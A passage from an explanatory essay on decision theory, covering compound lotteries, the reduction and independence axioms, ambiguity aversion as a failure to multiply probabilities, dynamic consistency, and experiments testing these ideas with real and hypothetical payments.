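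The rule has the required property. If the smallest certainty equivalent of p is at least x, then p is at least as good as x under every function in the set. Each function ranks lotteries by expected utility, so p mixed with q is at least as good as x mixed with q under every function. The smallest certainty equivalent of the mixture of p and q therefore can't be below that of the mixture of x and q.

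The rule also explains why the agent dislikes having uncertainty resolved in stages. An agent that folds back uses the least favourable function at each point in the tree, and the function can differ from point to point. In a single draw, it has to use one function for the whole lottery. When a coin picked between P and Q, the agent valued P with its "bent" function and Q with its "plain" one. No single function gave both such low values, so the mixture was worth 12.5 more in one draw than in two stages. This difference is the gradual resolution premium.

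Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also derive the model from an agent that can't compare some lotteries with sure sums, and takes the sure sum whenever it is in doubt. This interpretation is attractive because the preference for one draw then follows from doubt about what things are worth, and the agent needs no special feelings about news. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) uses the same kind of caution to explain loss aversion and the endowment effect (people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it).

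### Is this just risk aversion?

Risk aversion neither implies a preference for one-shot resolution nor follows from it. For example, a Gul agent with b = 1 whose utility is the square of the amount of money is fond of long shots. If it wins 100 when two fair coins both land heads, the average payout is 25. As a single draw with a 25% chance, the prospect is worth 37.8 to the agent, so it would refuse a sure 25 instead. The prospect is worth only 33.3 if the agent watches the coins land one after the other, so it would pay 4.5 to have the uncertainty settled at once.

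Conversely, the rank-dependent agent that squares probabilities dislikes any increase in risk that leaves the average unchanged, yet it preferred to have its uncertainty settled in two steps rather than one.

An economist who measures someone's risk aversion from single gambles therefore doesn't know what that person would pay for fewer stages. When the premiums for avoiding risk and for avoiding stages are both positive, they add up. Dillenberger suggests that this may be why people buy overpriced insurance on small things, and cites a retailer that charged $1.70 a week to insure a $90 phone, or nearly $90 a year for cover with a fair price closer to $9. The insurance replaces a long series of small weekly risks with certainty. Salesmanship or poor arithmetic could also explain the price.

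### Disappointment and changes of belief

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (1999) was the first to suggest that it might matter economically whether uncertainty resolves gradually or all at once. He worked through an example in which an agent with Gul's preferences dislikes gradual resolution. Dillenberger's theorem identifies the feature of those preferences that causes this dislike and shows how far the result extends to other preferences.

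Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2009) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Their agent gets utility from what it consumes and also from changes in what it expects to consume, and bad news hurts more than equally good news pleases. We can apply a simple version, in which bad news counts double, to the earlier example of two coins and a prize of 100.

- If the agent hears only the final result, its expected payout either rises by 75 (with probability 25%) or falls by 25. The good and bad news each average 18.75, so the net cost is 18.75.
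- If it watches each coin, its expected payout first moves up or down by 25, and then, if the first coin landed heads, up or down by 50. Each toss has an average net cost of 12.5, or 25 in total.

An agent who watches both coins may get its hopes up and then be disappointed. Gul's agent also avoids watching both, but for a different reason. It gets no utility from news itself, and applies a formula that penalises disappointing prizes at every stage. Kőszegi and Rabin also predict a weak preference for hearing sooner, while Dillenberger assumes time neutrality.

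Other theories predict the opposite. In a 2015 model by Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica, people like to receive news in pieces because they enjoy suspense. Richard Thaler argued in 1985 that people prefer to experience gains separately and losses together.

### Do people want their news all at once?

Part of Dillenberger's motivation was that people invest less when they see their returns more often, although *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) attributes this to how often they can revise their decisions. Experiments that let people choose how to receive news test the preference for settling uncertainty all at once more directly.

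Zimmermann (2015), in *Clumped or Piecewise*, let subjects in a lottery choose between hearing the result all at once and hearing it in pieces. He found little support for a systematic aversion to hearing it in pieces, and about half the subjects chose each option. An even split would be expected if subjects were indifferent, but it could also come from two groups with opposite preferences.

Peter and van Oldeniel (2023), in *Information preferences and reference points*, separated the preference for learning results one at a time from the preference for learning them sooner or later. Their subjects took part in two lotteries, each with a 10% chance of 22 euros and a 90% chance of 4 euros. Some chose between learning the combined result the next day and learning one result the next day and the other the day after. Others chose only which day to learn the combined result. For half the subjects,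 the experimenters described the same payoffs as losses from a starting balance of 52 euros.

When the lotteries were described as gains, 41% of people chose the combined result over the two pieces. When both options gave a combined result, 55% chose the earlier day. So people wanted the pieces enough to accept a delay. When the lotteries were described as losses, people showed no clear preference. An agent that cares only about its final sum of money would ignore the description, and Dillenberger's agent would never strictly prefer the pieces.

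However, such an agent had little reason to object, because the stakes were small. Under Gul's formula with b = 1, the two lotteries are worth 9.99 euros if the subject hears both results together and 9.89 euros if the subject hears them separately. A very mild taste for suspense would outweigh that ten-cent difference. The experiment is good evidence that some people like to receive good news gradually, but not that they have no gradual resolution premium when more is at stake.

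People tend to want the news all at once when a lottery decides whether they will receive electric shocks. This fits both Kőszegi and Rabin's theory and Dillenberger's, but the contrast with gains is hard to explain with either, and especially hard to explain with Allais's choices. A recursive agent that shares the majority preferences in Kahneman and Tversky's questions would want the 20% chance of winning 4,000 settled in one draw and the 20% risk of losing 4,000 settled in two. The experiments suggest something closer to the reverse, although people may treat shocks differently from monetary losses.

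The choice also depends on whether the uncertainty is about the size of a prize or the chance of winning it. Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter (2024), in *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, gave subjects three cards and removed two at random, either together or one at a time. The cards showed sums of money, such as $40, $60 and $80, or chances of winning $100, such as 40%, 60% and 80%. With gains, about 76% of subjects chose to remove the cards one at a time when they showed money, but only 44% did when they showed chances. Gul's formula with b = 1 gives removing both together the higher value in each case, at $55.0 against $53.3 for the money cards and $39.9 against $37.9 for the chance cards, so it matches the majority's choice for chances but not for money. Lee and colleagues think that people care about the work of processing the information, which they call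 "process utility". Removing the cards one at a time also delayed the full answer, so some subjects may have chosen it because they liked waiting.

Nielsen's experiment is closest to Dillenberger's setting, because some of her subjects chose among actual compound lotteries with a 50% overall chance of a high prize. She found no evidence of aversion to gradual resolution, and on the whole her subjects preferred it to one-shot resolution. People who make Allais's choices and also like gradual resolution don't contradict Dillenberger's theorem, which applies only to agents that meet Segal's conditions. If all their choices satisfy negative certainty independence, they must violate one of those conditions. In Nielsen's compound lotteries, time neutrality is an obvious candidate, since her subjects preferred to delay resolution.

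## Is dislike of unknown probabilities a failure to multiply probabilities?

In most of the examples so far, the agent knew the odds. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between known and unknown odds. A *known urn* holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. An *unknown urn* holds 100 red and black balls in undisclosed proportions. A person picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins 100 if the colour matches. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the known urn.

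No probabilities for the unknown urn fit these choices. Someone who would rather bet on red from the known urn seems to think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. But they would also rather bet on black from the known urn, so they seem to give black less than 50% too, and the two chances add up to less than 100%. Economists call uncertainty with unknown odds *ambiguity*, and a preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*. An *ambiguity-neutral* agent treats the two urns alike.

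The multiple-priors rule explains Ellsberg's choices by having the agent assume the worst mix. In 1987, Segal proposed an explanation in which the agent has ordinary probabilities for everything but doesn't multiply them.

### The unknown urn as a two-stage lottery

Segal's agent has a *second-order belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible mix. This makes a bet on red a compound lottery, in which the first stage determines the mix and the second determines the colour of the ball. If the agent's belief treats the colours alike, the overall chance of winning is 50%. Under reduction only that overall chance matters, so the agent is ambiguity neutral, whereas an agent that folds back may not be.

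Suppose the agent uses Gul's formula with b = 1, so a chance p of winning 100 is worth 100p/(2 − p). A bet on the known urn, which has even odds, is worth 33.3. The agent thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to hold 25 or 75 winning balls out of 100. The bet is worth 14.3 if there are 25 and 60 if there are 75. Folding back leaves an even chance of 14.3 or 60, which is worth 29.5. The agent would pay up to 3.8 to bet on the known urn instead. This amount is its gradual resolution premium, which here looks like a dislike of unknown odds.

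More uncertainty about the mix doesn't always make the bet worse. Suppose that either all the balls win or none do, at even odds. The mix then determines whether the bet wins, so by time neutrality the bet is worth the same as any other even chance of 100, which is again 33.3.

Calling the mix a stage is odd because nobody opens the urn before the draw. The agent learns only the colour of one ball, and all its uncertainty is settled in a single step. The first stage exists only in how the agent thinks about the bet, much as the players in Dekel and colleagues' games had to imagine one coin landing before the other.

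The idea is older than Segal's model. Halevy and Ozdenoren (2022), in *Uncertainty and Compound Lotteries*, credit the economist Vernon Smith with first conjecturing that people who avoid the unknown urn would also avoid compound lotteries with known odds. Smith wrote that if they did, we should ask "are there risks that are not risks?"

### Which recursive agents always dislike ambiguity?

Segal's account doesn't require Gul's formula. Segal himself used rank-dependent utility and showed that under certain conditions it produces Ellsberg's choices for bets with one good prize and one bad one. In *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse*, Evren (2017) identified the preferences that make the agent ambiguity averse whatever it believes and however many results a draw can have. These are exactly the preferences that satisfy negative certainty independence, the condition under which a recursive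 agent prefers one-shot resolution.

Negative certainty independence implies ambiguity aversion by Dillenberger's theorem, because replacing a second-order belief with its average turns a compound lottery into its one-shot version. The converse is harder to prove because of the definition Evren uses. An agent is ambiguity averse if there are some definite odds such that it never values a bet above the lottery those odds would give, and these odds need not be the average of its beliefs. Evren therefore looks for beliefs for which only the average satisfies the definition, and finds enough of them to prove that ambiguity aversion implies negative certainty independence.

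Gul's agent with b = 1 is therefore averse to ambiguity in every urn, and so is any agent with cautious expected utility. Most rank-dependent agents are not averse in every urn. Evren gives an example with four possible results in which the agent meets Segal's conditions but isn't ambiguity averse. He also shows that any agent who violates independence makes either Ellsberg's choices or the opposite ones, given a suitable second-order belief over just three states.

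A model in which people always dislike ambiguity may be inaccurate. Evren cites experiments suggesting that people prefer not to know the exact odds when a gain is unlikely. Gul's agent prefers to know them. It values a known 10% chance of 100 at 5.3, but values the bet at only 3.7 if the chance is equally likely to be 20% or zero. In 2015, Dillenberger and Segal constructed a recursive agent that dislikes ambiguity when a gain is fairly likely and likes it when a gain is unlikely, which requires giving up negative certainty independence.

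### Expected utility at both stages

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the *smooth ambiguity model* in 2005. Their agent also has a second-order belief, but it maximises expected utility at both stages, with different curvature at each. If the agent gives probability μᵢ to mix i, it values a bet at

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\varphi\big(E_i[u]\big),$$

where Eᵢ[u] is the bet's expected utility under that mix. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes having its expected utility depend on the mix. If φ is linear, it is ambiguity neutral. The algebra is the same as for Kreps and Porteus's agent, which applied one utility function to today's risks and another to tomorrow's.

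The table below compares Gul's agent, who folds back with b = 1, with a smooth agent whose utility equals money and whose φ is the square root. The values are certainty equivalents of a bet that pays 100.

| Belief about the urn | Gul's formula | Smooth model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the balls win | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| 25% or 75% of the balls win | 29.5 | 46.7 |
| Any number of ten balls, from 0 to 10, equally likely | 31.0 | 41.7 |
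| All the balls win or none do | 33.3 | 25.0 |

The smooth agent values the bet less as its beliefs about the mix spread out, so it likes the all-or-none urn least. It never makes Allais's choices, because it maximises expected utility whenever it knows the odds. By contrast, Segal's agent can make Ellsberg's choices only if it violates the independence axiom for single-stage lotteries.

Whether the smooth agent fails to multiply probabilities is a matter of interpretation. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji prefer to say that it doesn't, because in their view the agent reduces a compound lottery as usual when it knows the odds at both stages, and keeps the stages separate only when the first-stage odds are its own beliefs. Kyoungwon Seo (2009) derived the same formula for an agent that also ranks compound lotteries with known odds. In Seo's version, the agent is ambiguity neutral if and only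 if it accepts reduction.

### When reduction rules out Ellsberg's choices

Halevy and Ozdenoren generalise one direction of Seo's result to agents that need not maximise expected utility at either stage. They call an agent *two-stage probabilistically sophisticated* if it has a second-order belief and ranks bets only by the compound lotteries this belief produces. The smooth agent and Segal's agent both meet this definition. An agent with multiple priors doesn't, because it values a bet by the worst mix, so improving the odds in any other mix doesn't change the bet's value.

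Halevy and Ozdenoren's axioms also require the agent to rank each bet as it would rank the same compound lottery with known odds. If the agent reduces those lotteries, it must value a bet by its average odds alone. This argument doesn't depend on any particular formula.

The theorem depends on treating a belief as equivalent to a known chance, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji reject in their interpretation. If someone multiplies known probabilities correctly and still avoids the unknown urn, the theorem's axioms don't describe that person, but the theorem still holds. Its converse doesn't hold, because an ambiguity-neutral agent may fail to reduce compound lotteries that no bet on the urn could produce.

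A thought experiment by Halevy and Ozdenoren suggests that a second-order belief may not be enough. Two urns hold two balls each, all red or black. A fair coin toss decided the colour of each ball in the first urn, so the chance is 25% for two reds, 25% for two blacks and 50% for one of each. Nobody knows how the second urn was filled. Suppose a person is indifferent between betting on red and on black from the second urn, and also between betting that its two balls match and that they differ. If they have a second-order belief, it must give two reds and two blacks the same probability, and give a mixed pair 50%. These are the known odds for the first urn, so the person should be indifferent between the two urns. But it would be natural to prefer the first. This is Ellsberg's problem again, one level up, and if a third stage were added to the belief, the same problem could arise at the level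 above.

### What the experiments found

In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) had people bet both on Ellsberg's urns and on compound lotteries with known odds at each stage. His subjects fell into three main groups. One group reduced the compound lotteries and was ambiguity neutral. The other two did neither, and they correspond to the two columns of the table above. One of these valued an all-or-none urn as much as an ordinary even chance, as Segal's agent does. The other liked a bet less the more the first stage spread out the odds, as the smooth agent does. According to Evren, 40% of Halevy's subjects behaved as Segal's theory predicts, and Halevy and Ozdenoren report that these two patterns were about equally common.

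In Halevy's data, whether someone reduced compound lotteries almost always showed whether they were ambiguity neutral. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido found a much weaker link in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (2015). In their 2011 draft of the paper, most ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound risks, and almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were not ambiguity neutral.

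The neutral subjects who failed to reduce contradict Seo's result but not Halevy and Ozdenoren's, which is only that reduction implies neutrality. The subjects who reduced compound risks without being neutral are a problem for both. All of them were among the more quantitatively skilled subjects. They could evidently multiply probabilities but still treated unknown odds differently, which fits Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's interpretation. In other samples, part of the link between neutrality and reduction may come from people who find every complicated bet hard to work out.

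*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) supports the same interpretation. The experiment tested both students and policy makers. Their attitudes to ambiguity were closely related to their attitudes to compound uncertainty, but much more so when one layer was subjective than when they knew all the odds. Most subjects reduced compound lotteries with known odds when the probabilities were simple enough.

Halevy and Ozdenoren say that Chew, Miao and Zhong (2017), Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) and Dean and Ortoleva replicated, strengthened or generalised Halevy's findings, and that the link also appears in a representative sample of Americans. They note that Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found their weaker link among French graduate engineers, so differences between samples may explain some of the disagreement.

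Measurement error, the subject of Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv's paper, may account for some more. People rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so someone who accepts reduction may price two equivalent lotteries slightly differently, and an experimenter who requires exact equality will misclassify that person. Random errors also weaken measured correlations. If half the variation in each of two measures is noise, two perfectly correlated attitudes will show a correlation of only 0.5.

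But pricing errors can also create a correlation between the two measured attitudes. Suppose an experimenter measures each attitude by how far a person's price for the ambiguous or compound bet falls below their price for the known urn. A person who overprices the known urn by mistake will then seem to dislike both ambiguity and compound risk. Even if everyone were indifferent among all three bets, independent errors with the same variance on each would produce a correlation of 0.5. A study therefore needs repeated measurements of the known urn's price before its correlation is good evidence that the attitudes are related.

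### What a correlation can and can't show

Even if the link is real and strong, it doesn't show that people avoid the unknown urn because they treat it as a compound lottery. They might dislike anything complicated and value both kinds of bet less for that reason, without forming a second-order belief. Or they might be pessimists who expect to be unlucky whenever bad luck is possible.

For this reason, Evren (2024) argues in *Second-Order Representations* that the correlations support models with second-order beliefs only indirectly. To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to test whether a single second-order belief, combined with a person's ranking of compound lotteries, can account for that person's choices between bets on the urn. Chew, Miao and Zhong did this for a case with two states, two possible mixes and some symmetry assumptions, which Evren considers a partial test.

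Different second-order beliefs can produce the same choices, which is an obstacle to a fuller test. Evren addresses this by observing how a person responds to news about the contents of an urn. The urn holds nine balls, three of them red and the rest black or white. The person first chooses between bets knowing only this, then chooses again after learning, say, that at most two balls are black. If the person updates by Bayes' rule, beliefs that produced the same choices before the news will generally produce different choices after it, so the experimenter can work out which belief the person held.

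Dean and Ortoleva found in 2015 that people who make Ellsberg's choices are also significantly more likely to make Allais's. Segal's theory predicts this link, which the smooth model doesn't predict. But Dean and Ortoleva show in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* that pessimism could also produce it. Their agent evaluates unknown odds by the worst of several priors and distorts known odds downwards.

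Dean and Ortoleva's model also allows an agent to be pessimistic about both known and unknown odds and still prefer the unknown urn. Suppose the agent values a known 50% chance of 100 at 33.3, but thinks that its chance of winning 100 with the unknown urn is at least 40% and values that bet at 40. It prefers the unknown urn because it distorts the known odds more. Dean and Ortoleva need a further axiom to rule this out.

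The direction of explanation matters because many theorists regard ambiguity aversion as reasonable and failure to reduce compound lotteries as a mistake. It is hard to hold both opinions if the two are the same thing. Halevy and Ozdenoren suggest that the arguments for ambiguity aversion may help to explain why people fail to reduce compound lotteries, and they don't conclude that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. How often people fail to reduce them when they know all the odds is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed.

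### Can an ambiguity-averse agent keep to its plans?

Unknown odds produce the same trouble with plans as Allais's choices did. Take an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, with at least 20 of each. An agent with multiple priors, whose utility equals money, has to choose between red and black, and a correct bet pays 100. If yellow pays 100 as well, the agent compares the following bets at the outset:

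- Red or yellow: the chance of winning could be as low as 50 in 90, so the bet is worth 55.6.
- Black or yellow: exactly 60 of the 90 balls win, so the bet is worth 66.7.

The agent plans to bet on black. Now suppose it draws a ball and learns, before choosing, that the ball isn't yellow. Of the red and black balls, at least 42.9% are red (30 out of 70) and at least 40% are black (20 out of 50). The agent therefore switches to red.

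Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that this can't happen if the set of priors is *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of the probabilities at successive stages, as in the earlier example with two draws. Here, the set must include every possible share of yellow balls combined with every possible share of black among the rest. Folding back over this enlarged set gives 55.6 for red or yellow and 53.3 for black or yellow, so the agent prefers red both before and after the news.

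This agent gives up a lot to stay consistent. The worst case for black or yellow combines the smallest number of yellow balls, 20, with the smallest share of black among the other 70, which gives 28 black balls and 42 red, though the agent knows that the urn has exactly 30 red balls. To keep its plans fixed, it has to take seriously a mix it knows to be false, and it no longer prefers the bet with the known two-thirds chance, which is the preference that multiple priors were meant to explain. It would also rather not learn whether the ball is yellow until after it has won or lost. Halevy and Ozdenoren insist, for second-order beliefs, that a rational agent should give no weight to a mix it knows to be false.

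Rectangularity is much easier to accept if the agent draws from a new unknown urn in every period. The agent then learns nothing about the next urn from the previous ones, so every combination of mixes is possible. Epstein and Schneider also studied this setting, and much of the later work starts from it.

### Why recursive agents can't mind ambiguity less as they get richer

The smooth agent has a different problem in that it may abandon its own plan. Suppose it is certain to receive 100 today, and tomorrow it will choose between a sure 47.5 and a bet on the urn with 25% or 75% winning balls. It doesn't discount the future. Today, it values the two plans by applying the square root to expected total utility over both days under each mix. The plan to bet has an expected total of 125 under the bad mix and 175 under the good mix, which the agent values the same as a sure 149.0. The safe plan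 gives only 147.5, so the agent plans to bet. Tomorrow, it counts only the utility still to come, so it values the bet at 46.7 and takes the sure 47.5.

The square root causes the reversal because an agent that uses it minds ambiguity less when it is better off. The agent counts the 100 as part of its wealth when it plans but not when it chooses.

Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, prove that this isn't limited to the smooth model. They consider agents who discount utility in the usual way and rank plans for consumption over an unlimited future. The agents are *monotone*, meaning that they rank one plan at least as high as another if it gives at least as good a stream of consumption whatever happens. The agents are also *recursive* in the paper's sense, meaning that they are dynamically consistent, ignore past consumption, and keep their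 ranking of two plans when both start a period later.

Such an agent has a certainty equivalent for the whole future and another for the uncertainty that the next period will settle. Marinacci and colleagues show that both must be *translation invariant*, meaning that adding a fixed amount of utility to every possible result raises the certainty equivalent by the same amount. The agent's attitude to ambiguity therefore can't change with its level of wealth or utility. The proof relies mainly on the ability to postpone plans. Putting a sure payoff in front of two plans mustn't change their ranking, even though it adds a constant to the total utility of both, as the 100 did in the example.

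Multiple priors pass this test, since adding a constant to every result raises the worst case by the same amount. The smooth model passes with φ(v) = −e^(−kv) but not with the square root. If the agent also likes to hedge, only *variational preferences* remain. Such an agent takes a plan's expected utility under each possible probability distribution, adds a penalty that is larger for less plausible distributions, and values the plan at the lowest total.

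The two certainty equivalents must also fit together. Write I₀ for the one that covers the whole future, I₊₁ for the one that covers the next shock s, u(hₜ) for the utility of consumption at date t, and β for the discount factor. Marinacci and colleagues' condition, which they call *generalized rectangularity*, is

$$I_0\Big(\sum_{t\ge 1}\beta^t u(h_t)\Big)=\beta\, I_{+1}\Big(s\mapsto \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, I_0\Big(\sum_{t\ge 1}\beta^t u(h_t^{s})\Big)\Big).$$

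The agent values the future in one step on the left side of the equation and in two steps on the right, first valuing what would follow each shock and then valuing the uncertainty about the shock. If both certainty equivalents are ordinary averages, the equation reduces to the rule that the average of the averages is the overall average. An experimenter could test whether a person meets the condition by measuring their I₀ from choices between whole plans and checking whether any I₊₁ satisfies the equation. If the agent learns over time, there is a separate equation for every possible history of shocks.

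An economist who believes that rich people worry less about unknown odds therefore has to either weaken monotonicity or give up the recursive structure that makes these problems tractable. Marinacci and colleagues suggest weakening monotonicity, although they also call it a basic tenet of rationality.

Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, asked when an agent in the smooth ambiguity model can be both dynamically consistent and separable. The agent must have a constant attitude to ambiguity, and its second-order belief must also meet a condition similar to rectangularity. Savochkin and colleagues conclude that the model can have both properties in fewer situations than one would hope.

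Outside those situations, a smooth agent has much the same options as an agent that makes Allais's choices. It can let the past affect its current preferences, or it can foresee its later choices and plan around them. On the first approach, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) describes how smooth and variational agents can revise their preferences after news and still follow their original plans. *Time-consistency of optimal investment under smooth ambiguity* (2021) compares the two approaches for an investor who doesn't know the average growth rate of share prices. The investor will later want to abandon the strategy that looks best at the outset. Under the best strategy that they would actually follow, the investor takes less risk at first and gradually takes more, as the perceived severity of the uncertainty about growth changes.

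## Do people break the reduction axiom or the independence axiom?

Segal argued for dropping reduction partly because he thought that people who make Allais's choices mostly keep compound independence and break reduction. Choices between single-stage lotteries can't show whether he was right, so an experimenter has to offer the same prizes and probabilities in stages.

### Where does the switch happen?

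An experimenter can offer the prizes in the running example in four ways. A person can choose outright between 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000. They can face the first draw and choose only if they get through it. They can be required to commit to a choice before the first draw. Or they can choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000 in a single draw, with the probabilities already multiplied out.

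Someone who makes Allais's choices takes the 3,000 when it is certain but chooses the riskier option in the single draw, so their preference must switch somewhere between those two choices. Each comparison below changes one feature of the choice.

| Comparison | Property that a switch violates | Agent that switches here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing outright or after getting through the draw | Separability | Machina's |
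| Choosing after the draw or committing before it | Dynamic consistency | Karni and Safra's |
| Committing before the draw or choosing in a single draw | Reduction | Segal's |

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky gave 141 people the version with advance commitment, and 78% chose the 3,000. That is almost the same as the 80% who chose it when it was offered outright, and far from the 35% who preferred it in the single draw. Preferences therefore switched between the advance-commitment version and the single draw, as Segal's theory predicts.

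Kahneman and Tversky called this the *isolation effect*. They argued that people simplify a choice by ignoring whatever the options have in common, which here is the first draw. Such people behave like Segal's agent, but they overlook a stage that his agent takes into account. The questions were also hypothetical, and nobody chose after an actual draw, so a failure of separability could have cancelled out a failure of dynamic consistency.

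### Experiments with real draws

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used real money to test four principles of dynamic choice. Their subjects chose differently depending on whether they had to commit before the draw or could wait until after it. This violates what they call *timing independence*, which is dynamic consistency in the table above. The result counts against Segal's theory and Machina's, since both were designed so that agents keep to their plans. It fits Karni and Safra's agent, which multiplies probabilities at the outset and ignores past risks later.

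In a later experiment, *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) tested separability on its own by offering people a choice between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. Some people chose straight away. Others first had to get through either one draw or a series of six, with a 25% overall chance of surviving in both cases.

| Earlier draws | People who started | People who reached the choice | Share who then gambled |
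| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48 | 48 | 56% |
| One | 162 | 50 | 48% |
| Six | 167 | 46 | 52% |

Machina's agent should gamble more often after surviving a draw, but these subjects gambled slightly less often, and the differences could easily be due to chance. With about 50 choices per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one. At the 95% confidence level, the data are compatible with survival raising the share of gamblers by up to about 11 percentage points. The same subjects' choices changed much more in a hypothetical questionnaire, where the share choosing the riskier option rose from 53% to 88% when the chances of winning were scaled down.

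Surviving a draw may also have made people cautious, in line with the advice not to push your luck, and this may have hidden the effect that Machina predicts. But when Cubitt and colleagues asked people to explain their choices, only 4 of the 144 who reached the choice mentioned anything that had already happened. The result supports Segal's assumption that past risks don't affect later choices. It doesn't help to choose between his agent and Karni and Safra's, which also ignores past risks.

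Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people. Nebout and Dubois (2014), in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, gave every version to the same subjects, so they could see which axioms each person violated. The size of the probabilities had an important influence on whether subjects violated reduction. More than a quarter of the subjects satisfied the independence axiom but violated two of the three properties in the table. This is possible because someone who switches choices twice returns to their original choice. A person who satisfies independence in single draws may therefore still violate reduction or dynamic consistency in a tree.

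### The payment problem

In the 2010 experiment, 329 people faced an earlier draw, and only 96 of them went on to make a choice. Most experimenters can't afford to recruit so many people who never choose, so they ask each person many questions, then draw one question at random and pay according to the answer.

But that random draw is itself the first stage of a compound lottery. Suppose an experimenter asks four questions. One offers a choice between 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and the other three pay nothing. A subject who multiplies probabilities sees a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. If she has Gul's preferences with b = 1, she will choose the gamble, although she would take the 3,000 if this were the only question. Segal's agent would choose the 3,000 in both cases, because a better lottery in one branch makes the whole compound lottery better for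 that agent.

Random payment therefore reveals people's true preferences if they satisfy compound independence, but it can distort the answers of people who keep reduction and violate independence. An experimenter who uses it to test which axiom people keep is already assuming that they satisfy compound independence.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, compared two ways of paying participants. One group answered a single question for money, while the other answered forty and was paid for one of them. The compound lotteries used a "double or nothing" rule. In one, a coin toss paid either $20 or $10, and anyone who got the $10 then tossed again for $20 or nothing, making the overall chance of $20 75%.

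In ten of the forty questions, the options were a compound lottery and a single draw with the same final probabilities. People who obey reduction should be indifferent between the two, and so perhaps choose each about half the time. Harrison and colleagues found no significant departure from an even split among people who answered one question (p = 0.342), but a clear one among those who answered forty (p < 0.0001). They concluded that random payment distorts tests of reduction, and kept that conclusion in the 2015 version of the paper, where they also warn that the same problem may affect studies of compound risk and ambiguity.

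The warning is reasonable, but the evidence that people accept reduction when they answer one question is weak. Only 32 people were in that group, and each answered one of the ten questions, so each question had about three answers. Three people choosing at random between two options would all agree a quarter of the time, so even a unanimous answer would mean little.

Random payment alone also can't produce this violation in someone who multiplies every probability. Her final chances over the whole experiment are the same whichever of the two options she picks, so she should still be indifferent. An agent that satisfies compound independence should give the same answer under either payment method. It seems more likely that the one-question group was too small to reveal a violation, or that people made more mistakes when answering forty questions.

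When people who answered forty questions gave inconsistent answers, they tended to prefer a compound lottery to the equivalent single draw. This was unexpected, because Dillenberger's agent would prefer the single draw, although Nielsen's subjects also tended to prefer gradual resolution.

Harrison and colleagues discuss a 1997 experiment by Jane Beattie and Graham Loomes in which people's choices depended heavily on how the questions were paid. One question offered four options, including £25 for two heads in a row and £62.50 for three. More than a third of people chose one of these coin gambles when the question was hypothetical, just over a fifth when it was one of four questions that might count, and one in twelve when it was the only question. Beattie and Loomes had expected this, because they thought people who were certain to play would imagine each toss and how they would feel at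 each stage. That seems consistent with valuing stages separately, but the experiment did not offer the same chances in a single draw, so the result could also be ordinary caution about real money.

### When people don't know the odds

Another approach is to draw the question that determines payment before subjects answer any. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) gave each of 157 subjects a sealed envelope containing that question at the start. They then tested dynamic consistency and separability with unknown odds.

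A bag held 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd cards, 33 were red and the rest were blue or yellow in unknown proportions, and the even cards had the same mix. Subjects picked one winning colour for odd cards and one for even. Picking blue for odd and yellow for even would win on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, however many were blue, while picking red for both would win on 66. The participant who had filled the bag had already drawn the winning card, and then announced whether it was odd or even. The subjects then chose again. If the card was odd, a bet on blue now had unknown odds, while a bet on red still won on 33 of the 100 odd cards.

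Of the 51 subjects who disliked unknown odds (the ambiguity-averse), 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated separability. Among ambiguity-neutral subjects, 21% violated each. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who had first combined blue and yellow, 17 switched to red after the announcement. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that a realistic theory of ambiguity should give up dynamic consistency before separability. They note that Adam Dominiak and others reached a similar result in 2012 by asking people to imagine the news.

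The experiment is weaker evidence against recursive preferences than it looks, because the subjects didn't know that they would receive news or choose again. A recursive agent that thought everything would be settled at once could combine blue and yellow, then switch to red when an unexpected stage appeared. If it had expected the announcement, it would have folded back and picked red for both from the start. Forty-three of the subjects did pick red for both, but Bleichrodt and colleagues think that most of them were taking a shortcut, since this choice cost only 5 cents on average and was easier to understand. Telling subjects about the announcement in advance would be a better test of whether people fold back.

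### Preference or bad arithmetic?

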